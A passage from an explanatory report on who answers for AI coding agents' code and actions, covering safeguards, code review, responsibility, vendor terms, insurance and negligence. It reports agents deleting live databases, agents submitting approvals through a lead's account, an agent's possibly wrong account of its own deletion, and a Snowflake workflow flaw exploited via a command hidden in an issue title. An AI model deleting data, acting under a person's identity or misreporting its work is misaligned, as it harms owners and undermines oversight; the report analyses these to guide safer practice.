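*Backups* limit the loss from a deletion if they work and the agent can't delete them as well. To test his, Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. *Delayed deletion*, such as Railway's 48-hour window, gives the owner time to notice a mistake.

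*Staged release*, which gives new code to a small share of users first, and *rollback* are useful against faulty code but not against a deleted database, because restoring old code doesn't restore data. (Replit's rollback feature was an exception, because it covered the database too.)

| Safeguard | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
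| Separate environments | Prevents it | Probably prevents it | Prevents it if each has its own credentials | Unclear |
| Second person's approval | Probably prevents it | Prevents it if the person sees what will go | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Doesn't prevent downtime |
| Delayed deletion | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | May not prevent downtime |
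| Staged release and code rollback | Little help | Little help | Little help | Little help |

Staged release has limits even against faulty code. If Microsoft had first sent the July fix to a few servers, those servers would probably have run normally, because the defect appeared only under an unusual combination of conditions. Testing the fix under heavier traffic than usual would have been more likely to expose the defect. In the shop, releasing the discount patch to 5 percent of customers would have reduced the loss from referral codes, but someone would still have had to notice that a few customers were getting 50 percent off.

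Some safeguards also reduce what an agent can do. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform, and he reviews each plan and types the commands himself. This is sensible for a small operation that has just lost its database, but it means agents can't work unattended on those systems. Delaying deletions restricts agents much less. It doesn't make an agent's mistakes rarer, but it reduces the average loss, *L* in the earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile. With Railway's new delay in place, PocketOS could have undone the deletion on Friday, before any of the rental companies' customers arrived.

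## Who answers for code that no one has read

The people involved in the deletions disagreed about who was at fault. Fault is even harder to assign for bad code, because several people may have handled a change without any of them reading it.

Suppose an agent rewrites an online shop's checkout in a 2,000-line pull request. A developer sees that the tests passed, skims the agent's summary, and approves and merges the change after three minutes. Reading every line in that time would have required a pace of 11 lines a second. Because the new code capitalizes referral codes, the shop gives away $40,000 in staff discounts before anyone notices.

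### Four questions about one approval

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things here:

| Question | What it asks | Answer for the three-minute approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led to the loss? | The agent's code, the approval, the missing tests and marketing's new codes |
| Accountability | Who must explain the decision and put things right? | The developer, unless the shop gave someone else that duty |
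| Blame | Who acted worse than they should have? | It depends on what the developer knew and how much time the shop allowed |
| Liability | Who has a legal duty to compensate someone? | Perhaps nobody, since the shop lost its own money |

The marketing team helped cause the loss, but it had no reason to expect a checkout rewrite to affect its codes. If a manager told the developer to approve 60 changes a day, which leaves eight minutes for each, the manager may deserve more of the blame. The agent also helped cause the loss, but it can't be accountable in any useful sense. It can't compensate anyone, and although it can generate an explanation, as Replit's agent did, the explanation may be wrong.

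### Why the approver seems accountable

The usual argument for holding the developer accountable has three premises:

1. Whoever merges a change vouches for it.
2. Vouching for code requires grounds for confidence in it.
3. Reading the code, or testing it adequately, supplies those grounds.

The first premise is enough to establish that the developer is accountable. The other two affect blame, because they determine whether the developer had a good reason to approve the change. A developer who merges without a good reason is still accountable for the change, but has little defense.

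The first premise depends on a person having decided to merge. That can't be checked at Manji's startup, where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account. An engineer there also approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Manji recommends that teams write down what a person's approval means. When software merges low-risk changes under a policy, as at Vercel, no person vouches for each change, so the people who set the policy are the natural ones to answer for it.

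The second premise depends on what "vouch" means. Someone who co-signs a friend's loan promises to pay if the friend doesn't, and can do so without knowing much about the friend's finances. An engineer who certifies a bridge states that it is safe, and needs evidence for that. A developer who approves a change might mean either, but colleagues and auditors usually treat approval as certification. Approving a change without evidence therefore misleads them, even if the developer is willing to take the consequences.

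The third premise is the hardest to sustain, because agents write faster than people can read. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes per change, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would take 625 people working eight hours each. According to Manji, Anthropic reports that its engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line.

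Smaller teams face the same pressure. An engineer at Manji's startup approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review. Together they changed 1,325 lines. The record doesn't show whether the engineer had studied them beforehand or review agents had done most of the reviewing.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones, and 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from the finding about review capacity.

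### The case for not reading

Some experienced programmers have concluded that they should stop reading agents' code. On July 23, 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, posted that he reads none of the code his agents write because he considers that the only way to benefit from their speed. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the post in full. Instead of reading the code, Martin surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests, quality metrics and *mutation testing*. Mutation testing reveals weak tests by automatically breaking the code in small ways, such as deleting a line, and checking whether any test fails.

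*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a developer who started in 1981, sides with Martin. It describes an argument between "craftsmen", who insist on reading every line, and "shippers", who think reading code is a mistake.

Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin comparing agents to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Programmers rarely inspect a compiler's output, and Martin says he has learned to trust a properly constrained AI in the same way, "within limits". Those limits matter because a compiler translates instructions that already specify what the program should do, while an agent has to fill in whatever the ticket leaves out, such as whether referral codes are case-sensitive. The comparison therefore holds only as far as the tests settle those questions.

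A second argument for not reading agents' code is that human review was never as good as its reputation. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, which concluded that code reviews "do not find" deep logical bugs. Monperrus argues that people are even less able to find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines from an agent, so their approval becomes a formality. He proposes that independent agents review routine changes, while people review risky or unusual changes and regulated code, for which a named person must be legally accountable.

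Monperrus presents no new experiment. His evidence that agents are capable enough includes scores above 80 percent on SWE-bench, which memorized fixes and weak tests can inflate. The benchmark also tests writing fixes, which is a different skill from finding faults in them. But he is probably right that rushed human approval offers little protection.

*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) gives an example from the data company Snowflake. On June 18, 2026, a change that listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix as a co-author removed a safeguard from one of Snowflake's automated workflows. Anyone could then open an issue with a command hidden in its title, and the workflow would run the command. Five days later, a security firm's testing agent used this flaw to get a login token for Snowflake's internal engineering and security projects. Snowflake fixed the flaw the same day and found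 no other intruder. The security firm could not tell whether Autofix had introduced the flaw or only missed it during a review.

Goldsmith assumes that a person approved the change, and argues that an automatic check for removed safeguards would have been more reliable. He calls such a check an *interlock*, after the device that stops a machine from running while its guard is open. An interlock produces the same result every time and can block a merge, whereas a human or AI reviewer might be swayed if the change is labeled a fix.

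Interlocks also miss some problems, though. Suppose the shop's tests check that the discount codes "spring10" and "SPRING10" both work. A mutation-testing program deletes the line that capitalizes codes, the "spring10" test fails, and the program counts this as a success for the tests. The tests could get a perfect score while the checkout gives away staff discounts. Mutation testing measures how thoroughly the tests check what the code does, so it can't show that the shop wanted something else.

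Reading every line might not have helped either. A developer who had never heard of the case-sensitive codes would see a sensible line that tidies up customers' typing. Both engineers at Manji's startup said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One said reading only the changed lines, "like a model would", added little.

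The third premise therefore needs amending. Reading and testing code can show what it does, but to be confident that it does the right thing, a developer must also know what users and the company need. Three minutes could have been enough if the developer had spent the previous week writing checkout tests with the marketing team. In the example, the developer knew only that the existing tests had passed, not whether they covered everything a 2,000-line rewrite might break.

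Martin's method still takes work. In August, according to Goldsmith, he said he barely looked at the code but told people to read an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, especially the part about what it had not done. He estimated that he worked five times faster overall, although agents did small tasks 10 to 20 times faster than he could. Checks and other overhead apparently accounted for much of the difference. By October, Seemann notes, Martin had backed away from one part of this approach, using a harness around the agents.

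### Seemann's answer

Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software engineering, had raised the question of accountability before Martin's post, in *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (March 2026). He asked how developers could know that a product works if they have barely looked at its code. He considered testing the best answer but did not think that having language models write the tests would solve the problem. If the software caused serious harm, he predicted, the developer would be left to answer for it, because the AI companies would say that they never meant anyone to use their systems without human supervision, and managers would say that they had paid the developer to handle technical matters.

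His example is James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison for his part in the company's emissions scandal. The case shows that courts can punish an individual engineer for what a company did. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat the three-minute approval, because Liang took part in deliberate cheating, whereas the developer failed to notice a mistake.

By October, Seemann had changed his mind about unread code. He called his earlier objection a knee-jerk reaction, since programmers who read code also miss errors. He now argued that automated development needs only to do better than people, and he saw no inherent barrier to a process in which nobody reads the code. But such a process can still produce bugs, and his view of who is accountable for them had not changed. He imagined a developer telling a judge that a language model wrote the bug, and the judge replying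 that the developer signed off on the release.

Together, his two articles show why leaving code unread doesn't remove accountability. Even if Martin's constraints catch more faults than a human reader would, someone still decides that those constraints are good enough and releases the code. Seemann expects many people to take that risk anyway. He compares them to drivers using Tesla's self-driving system, which Denmark approved in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible.

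### How much review agents' code gets

In a sample of 230 agent pull requests that public projects merged in May and early June 2026, 44.3 percent had no human reviewer, according to Amplifying. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3 percent for Claude Code to 87.5 percent for Cursor. The median time to merge was 25 minutes for Claude Code and 11 minutes for Codex.

The sample is small, so even if it were random, the true share without a reviewer could be anywhere from about 38 to 51 percent, and the figures for individual agents are much less certain. The sample also leaves out private code. Most importantly, Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author. A change therefore counts as unreviewed if a developer runs Claude Code under a personal account, reads every line and merges the result, but as reviewed if a colleague clicks "approve" without opening the files.

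Such definitions can reverse a study's conclusions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

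The choice of projects matters too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied the agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller set, merged or not. No one, human or AI, had reviewed 61.4 percent of them, and a person had taken part in reviewing only about 16 percent. But when they compared agents and people within the same projects, the difference almost vanished:

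| Pull requests in the same projects | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| People's comments that gave an AI tool an instruction | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often but did different things. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a failed check. Some of the rest were remarks like "thanks", so the table can't show how closely anyone read the code.

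*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked for visible effects of review. Of 364 merged agent pull requests, 288 (79.1 percent) showed no round of feedback and no reviewer edits. Some of that code was probably good enough to accept unchanged, and developers may have corrected some of it before opening the pull request.

#### When the reviewer is also an AI

In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. Only 14 percent said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

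Studies of automated reviewers in 2025 were not encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2 percent of agents' pull requests when only automated tools had commented, and 68.4 percent when only people had. This doesn't show that the tools did a worse job, because people may have ignored the pull requests that nobody wanted, leaving only the tools to comment, and a good reviewer would also lower the merge rate by catching bad code. The study's count of useful comments is better evidence. In 59 of the 98 pull requests that projects closed after an automated review alone, fewer than a third of the comments raised a significant problem, though a keyword search may have missed some. The paper also cites a finding that developers acted on 60 percent of people's comments, but on only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of automated reviewers'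 comments.

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 7,416 automated comments. The comments averaged 8.7 out of 10 for conciseness but 6.9 for relevance, and relevance fell somewhat as the number of comments on a pull request rose. A developer with three minutes to read twenty comments could easily miss the only important one.

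Today's reviewers are probably better, but a better model doesn't remove shared blind spots. An agent that writes the checkout without knowing about the referral codes is likely to overlook them again when it reviews its own work. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests several independent agents, perhaps built on different models. That should help with ordinary mistakes, but not with a requirement that nobody has written down.

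### Rules that name a person

Many reviewers care more about whether a person takes responsibility for code than about whether an AI wrote it. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they did not reject AI-written pull requests as a category. The effort they would put into reviewing one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and an identifiable owner after the merge. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the contributor skipped.

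The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have made similar expectations a written rule. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person who submits the code must review all AI-generated code, sign off personally and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug must say what it could not build or test, and must never send a report itself.

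The Linux kernel's policy on AI-assisted code grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Contributors must also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. The tag originally named the model, but Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming the model gave its maker free advertising.

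Martin's method would break the kernel's rule, which requires a person to review the code however strong the tests are. The rule is hard to enforce because maintainers can't tell whether a contributor read a patch or glanced at it for three minutes. But it settles in advance who must answer questions about the patch, and contributors who sign off can't later blame the agent.

Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve the result, but that approval doesn't count toward the number the project requires, so another reviewer must approve it. This treats the developer as a kind of co-author, which makes sense because someone who wrote a misleading request may not notice that Copilot followed it too literally.

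The protection depends on GitHub identifying both the agent that did the work and the person who asked for it, so it fails when agents use people's accounts. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and requiring approval from someone on a list that contains only people. A project that lets Copilot's approvals count would need a similar rule to ensure that a second person looks at each change.

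### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In 2004, long before coding agents existed, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold others responsible for what they could foresee and control. If neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behavior, it may be unfair to hold either responsible for the harm it does.

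The gap seems narrow in the case of the three-minute approval. The agent's maker could not have known about the shop's referral codes, and the developer could not have predicted that specific error. But any developer can foresee that an unread 2,000-line change may contain a serious bug, and this developer could have delayed the merge. Matthias's argument is stronger when an agent acts directly on a live system, because its owner may have no chance to inspect the action first.

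The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that people will hold someone responsible who had little control. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Seemann's developer is in this position, left without an excuse after the AI company and the manager have both given theirs.

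One objection to the responsibility gap is that organizations can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The kernel's sign-off rule does this, and the shop could name one person to answer for every change to the checkout, whether a person or an agent writes it. Nobody would need to predict the agent's behavior, because the named person would have accepted the duty in advance.

Monperrus instead argues that agent reviews can come under the same institutional controls as other automated checks, and that ethical questions belong in software planning and in monitoring after release. This division of labor is reasonable, but a company would still have to decide who answers when an automated check approves harmful code.

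Assigning accountability in advance also doesn't settle who is to blame. If the shop makes the developer answer for 60 changes a day, it has only formalized a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for failures they had little control over. The arrangement is fair only if the named person has enough time to check the changes, access to people who know the requirements, and the authority to refuse a merge without being punished for the delay. A developer who had all of these and still approved the rewrite after three minutes deserves most of the blame, but if the shop withheld them, more of it belongs with whoever set the pace.

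A rule of this kind binds only the people who work under it. The shop can decide which employee must explain the referral-code error, but if a faulty checkout had overcharged customers, the shop could not have used an internal policy to decide who owed them money.

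## How contracts and insurance divide the loss

The tool vendor has a contract with the deploying company, which has separate contracts with its employees, contractors and customers. Each contract binds only the parties to it. If a faulty checkout overcharges the online shop's customers by $40,000, the shop owes them refunds even if an agent wrote all the code. The shop can ask the vendor to contribute, but the vendor's terms will probably leave the shop with nearly all of the bill. People who have no contract with any of these parties must rely on other areas of law, such as negligence.

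### What vendors promise and refuse

A *warranty* is a promise about the quality of a product or service. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business customers, Anthropic warrants little more than that it has the authority to enter the agreement. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI also promised that its services would work largely as its documentation described. If the documentation had described an agent as always asking before it deletes files, a customer could have made a claim if it deleted files without asking, but an ordinary bug in code the agent wrote would not have broken that promise. A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

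A *disclaimer* excludes promises that the law might otherwise add to a contract, such as a promise that a product is fit for a particular purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Cognition and Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) supply their services "as is" and leave customers to check the results. GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate output before they use it. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to people without a business agreement, put all the risks of using Cursor's suggestions on the user. Anysphere added that wording in June 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*).

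Some vendors now make customers responsible for an agent's actions as well as its code. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) counts an agent's actions as part of its output and disclaims liability for the consequences if the customer fails to review that output. A customer who lets Devin work unattended can't review each action before it happens, and so bears the risk. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for the actions of agentic features and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Judging how much oversight is appropriate resembles the earlier calculation of when human review is worthwhile, except that the customer bears nearly all of the loss if the calculation is wrong.

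Two more clauses limit what the vendor pays if it is at fault. An *exclusion of consequential loss* means the vendor doesn't pay for knock-on losses, such as sales missed during an outage. A *cap* sets a maximum on what it pays for the remaining losses. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually when an outsider sues them. Anthropic indemnifies business customers if someone claims that code its models wrote infringes a copyright, but not if the code gives away staff discounts by mistake.

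### An agent deletes its user's database

Suppose a company pays $2,400 a year for a coding agent, and the agent deletes the company's live database. The backups fail. Rebuilding the data costs $100,000, and the company loses $400,000 in profits while its service is down.

Under Anthropic's business terms, the exclusion of consequential loss removes the $400,000. It may remove the rest too, because the list of excluded losses includes lost data. The company could argue that the cost of rebuilding is a direct loss. Even if it wins that argument and proves that Anthropic was at fault, the cap limits its claim to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months:

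$2,400 ÷ $500,000 = 0.48 percent

The company therefore bears at least $497,600. If it had signed up only three months before the loss, it would have paid $600 in fees and could have recovered at most 0.12 percent of the loss.

| Terms | Most the company could recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | $2,400 | 0.48% |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | $2,400, with no cap for gross negligence | 0.48% |
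| Anysphere, without a business agreement | $1,200 | 0.24% |

The third row is lower because Anysphere sets its cap at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. It also makes users solely responsible for data loss if they let Cursor run code without confirmation. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for trial versions of its products to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower, so this company could recover at most 0.2 percent.

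With other vendors, the company might recover nothing. GitHub accepts no liability to individual users for lost data. Cognition makes its business customers responsible for backups and rejects liability for the destruction of "Customer Data". That term covers data customers submit through the service, so a customer could argue that it excludes a database the agent reached on its own with a stray access token.

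A cap based on fees makes sense for the vendor, because a $2,400 subscription can put a database of any value at risk. If each year one customer in 10,000 lost $500,000, full compensation would cost the vendor an average of $50 per customer. If one in 100 did, the average would be $5,000, more than twice the fee. Nobody has published a reliable rate for such losses, so a vendor that promised full compensation would have to guess how much to charge.

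Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher liability cap. For a small company, better backups are a more realistic protection than a claim against the vendor.

### Business and consumer terms

A company may not know which terms its engineers are working under. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to Claude Code when people use it through a Free, Pro or Max plan. If an engineer uses a personal Max plan to work on the company's code, those terms apply, and the company may have no contract with Anthropic for that work.

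The consumer terms are worse for the user. Anthropic makes users responsible for all of the agent's actions and excludes liability even for direct losses, as far as the law allows. It caps any remaining liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Users don't get the copyright indemnity that business customers get, and they agree to indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their use of the service, including claims about products they build with it. If someone sued Anthropic over the shop's checkout, Anthropic could in principle seek its costs from the engineer personally. Business customers give a narrower indemnity, mainly for claims about their own data and for prohibited uses.

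GitHub also treats individual users and business customers differently. Individual users must indemnify GitHub against claims arising from output they put in their products. According to ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot*, GitHub's older business terms for Copilot extended any promise to defend the customer against outsiders' claims to cover Copilot's suggestions. GitHub's *Customer Terms* now limit those older terms to licenses bought from GitHub before March 5, 2026, and list a new agreement for AI services in their place. Anysphere also has a separate business contract, its *Master Services Agreement*, on a page headed "Cursor is now Grok Build". A company that wants business terms would therefore need to buy the accounts itself and keep engineers from using personal ones on its code.

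### When a limit on liability may fail

Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses. But in California, whose law Anthropic applies to customers outside Europe, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. The state's supreme court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also covers clauses that only limit damages, though it left companies free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

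Gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care, is another possible exception. An unexpected deletion probably wouldn't qualify. The customer would have a better case if the vendor knew that its agent often ignored a "never delete" setting and kept selling the setting as a safeguard. If the vendor lied about the setting, the customer could also allege fraud.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is extremely one-sided and that the customer had no real chance to negotiate. Businesses usually find this harder to prove than consumers do. Consumers in the European Union have stronger protection, because unfair terms in standard consumer contracts don't bind them. OpenAI publishes separate terms for individuals in Europe, the *Europe Terms of Use*.

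Many of these disputes will never reach a court. Anthropic requires business customers to arbitrate disputes privately and give up class actions, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement also required arbitration. An arbitrator can refuse to apply an unlawful cap, but arbitration is usually confidential and doesn't set a precedent. Customers may therefore wait a long time for a public ruling on whether these caps apply when an agent deletes a database.

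### Why vendors cover copyright claims

By the end of 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other companies had offered to protect paying customers against copyright claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Malfunctions expose the vendor to a different kind of risk than copyright claims do.

The vendor is better placed to prevent copying because it chooses the training data, which customers can't inspect. Copyright suits tend to raise the same questions about training and copying, so one successful defense can help with many customers' cases. The loss from a malfunction depends largely on what the customer controls, including the agent's permissions, the backups and the value of the data. Full cover for these losses might also make some customers less careful.

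This argument has limits, because the customer can't inspect how a model decides to run a deletion command any more than it can inspect the training data. In principle, a vendor could cover failures of its own safeguards, such as when an agent deletes data despite a setting that should block deletions. That would leave customers responsible for their own permissions and give the vendor a financial reason to make its safeguards work.

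OpenAI's copyright cover also excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with non-OpenAI products. Read literally, that could exclude most code an agent writes for an existing codebase. Reviewers often edit an agent's work before merging it, as they did in dotnet/runtime. Anthropic's exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. If an agent copies a protected function and an engineer renames one variable, Anthropic's cover should still apply.

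Cognition promises to defend customers against claims that its "Services" infringe a copyright, but its definition of "Services" leaves out the output of its agent, Devin. The promise therefore seems to protect a customer if Devin itself infringes, but not if the code Devin writes does.

### The Copilot lawsuit and who owns the code

The best-known lawsuit over AI-written code is *Doe v. GitHub*, which anonymous programmers filed against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. They argued that Copilot reproduced their open-source code without the credit and notices its licenses require. In 2024 the judge dismissed their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing copyright information from a work, because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies. Claims for breach of the open-source licenses survived. The judge let the programmers appeal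 immediately and paused the rest of the case. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed to hear the appeal.

The appeal concerns whether the act applies only to identical copies. An agent that reproduces a function will often rename its variables to match the new codebase, so the act would apply to many more cases if it covered near copies. Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The programmers did not bring an ordinary claim for copyright infringement, so the appeal won't settle whether training on public code is lawful or when an agent's code infringes a copyright.

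Companies that use agents also face a risk from open-source licenses. OpenAI warns that code from Codex may be subject to these licenses, and GitHub makes users responsible for finding out whether they need a license. Some open-source licenses require anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to publish the program's source. If an agent copied such code into the shop's phone app, the shop might have to remove it or publish the app's source.

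The shop may also be unable to stop others from copying its agent's code, because American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of the result. A person can still own the parts they write, and sometimes a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material.

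If an engineer gives an agent the discount ticket and merges the fix unchanged, the new lines probably have no copyright in the United States. If the engineer rewrites half of a new checkout the agent wrote, copyright may protect that half.

Vendors' terms can't create a copyright where the law doesn't recognize one. Anthropic gives business customers its rights, "if any", in the output, and under GitHub's older Copilot terms, GitHub does not own suggestions, according to ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*. Such clauses mean only that the vendor won't claim the code as its own. The shop can still protect its code as a trade secret by keeping it private. The lack of copyright matters more for a company that publishes its code under a license, because someone who copies unprotected code may not need the license.

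### Employees and contractors

The developer who approved the checkout rewrite after three minutes could lose the job but probably wouldn't have to pay the shop $40,000. Employers generally bear the cost of ordinary mistakes at work. California also requires them to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. Employees who deliberately cause harm have much less protection. The rules vary by country. An employee who works through a personal account also risks having the vendor seek its own costs from them.

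Independent contractors usually have much less protection, because they make their own promises to the client. Suppose an agency builds an online shop for $80,000, promises that the software will meet the specification, and accepts liability up to its fee. A coding agent's error then costs the client $60,000, all of which the agency owes. If the agency pays $2,400 a year for the coding agent, a typical business cap limits what it can recover from the vendor to that amount, so it bears at least $57,600 of the loss.

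Agencies also often promise that their work is original and that the client will own the copyright. An agency that relies on coding agents may be unable to keep either promise, because the code might include someone else's work or have no copyright to transfer. It would be safer to disclose the use of agents, check the code for copied material and transfer whatever rights exist. The agency should also cap its liability at the amount its insurance will pay.

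### Which insurance might respond

General liability insurance was never the main cover for faulty software. Much of the evidence in *Agent Liability and Insurance* (2026), a blog article for Codex users, concerns this type of insurance, so the article goes too far in concluding that a company's existing insurance "almost certainly" doesn't cover harm from agents' code.

*General liability* insurance mainly covers injuries to other people and damage to their physical property. Standard American policies don't treat electronic data as physical property, so they would not normally have paid for a deleted database even before insurers introduced AI exclusions.

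In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO forms are the basis for many American policies, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Agent Liability and Insurance*, the broadest excludes injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes claims such as libel. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes harm from finished products and completed work. By April, insurers including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had filed to use the exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the filings. An insurer still has to add an exclusion to each policy, so the approval rate doesn't show how many policies contain one.

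The exclusions matter most when software controls something physical. If agent-written code in a heating system starts a fire, an insurer that might once have paid under a general liability policy might now refuse. The insurer and the company could also disagree about whether the exclusion applies to code that an agent wrote and an engineer later edited.

*Professional indemnity* insurance, which Americans usually call errors and omissions cover, is a better fit for the agency's $60,000 debt to its client. It pays for losses that a company's professional mistakes cause to others. David Halbreich, an insurance lawyer interviewed in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), explains that these policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. Some policies exclude anything that happened before a *retroactive date*. If the agency merges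 faulty code in June 2026 and the client complains in February 2027, the 2027 policy would normally cover the claim, unless its retroactive date is after the merge.

When one company buys another, the old insurance policy often gets an extension for claims about conduct before the sale, and a new policy covers conduct after it. Halbreich warns that a claim involving both periods may fall outside both policies. A software company could face this gap in coverage if its faulty billing code overcharges clients before and after the sale.

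Cyber insurance is the type most likely to pay for the deleted database, because it can cover data restoration and income lost during an outage. But some policies pay only after an attack or break-in, and the agent in the example used access that the company had given it. The company would need a policy that also covers accidental system failures.

| Loss | Policy most likely to respond | Possible obstacle |
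|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the company's own database | Cyber | The policy covers attacks but not accidents |
| An agency's faulty code costs a client sales | Professional indemnity | The mistake came before the retroactive date |
| Faulty heating software starts a fire | General liability | One of the new AI exclusions |
| The shop gives away $40,000 in staff discounts | Perhaps none | The shop lost its own money through a pricing error |

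Insurers now ask applicants how they supervise AI, and Zorz notes that an insurer may treat the answers as warranties and use them to deny a claim. The answer "a person reviews every change" might have been false at the startup in Manji's study, where agents submitted some approvals through the technical lead's account. A company that lets software merge low-risk changes should describe that policy in its application.

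Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Testudo, which launched in January 2026, offers up to $9.25 million per customer for legal costs and claims by outsiders over generative AI output, according to *Agent Liability and Insurance*. It covers copyright claims, injuries to people who relied on AI guidance, and financial losses from careless misstatements. A client's lost sales from buggy code may not fit any of those categories, so an agency would need to check the wording before relying on the policy. The policy wouldn't pay a company for its own deleted database, because it covers only what the company owes to others.

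## When someone is liable for carelessness

People who have no contract with a software company can sometimes make it pay for a loss by proving *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. Suppose a company sells software that controls heating systems. Its coding agent removes a temperature limit while tidying up the code, a developer merges the change without reading it, and a boiler overheats. The fire destroys $200,000 worth of stock in the warehouse next door. The warehouse owner never agreed to the company's terms, so the liability caps and disclaimers in those terms don't apply.

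The owner would have to prove four things:

1. *Duty*: the defendant had a legal duty to take care not to harm people in the owner's position.
2. *Breach*: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. *Causation*: reasonable care would have prevented the fire.
4. *Recoverable loss*: the loss was foreseeable and of a kind that courts compensate in negligence.

English and American courts use roughly the same four elements, though the details vary between American states. The owner has to prove all four for the claim to succeed. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the owner has to convince the court that the claim is more likely true than not.

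### The UK taskforce's legal statement

Few courts have decided cases about harm from AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026, predicts in detail how judges would approach them. The taskforce is a government-backed group of judges and lawyers chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the country's most senior judges.

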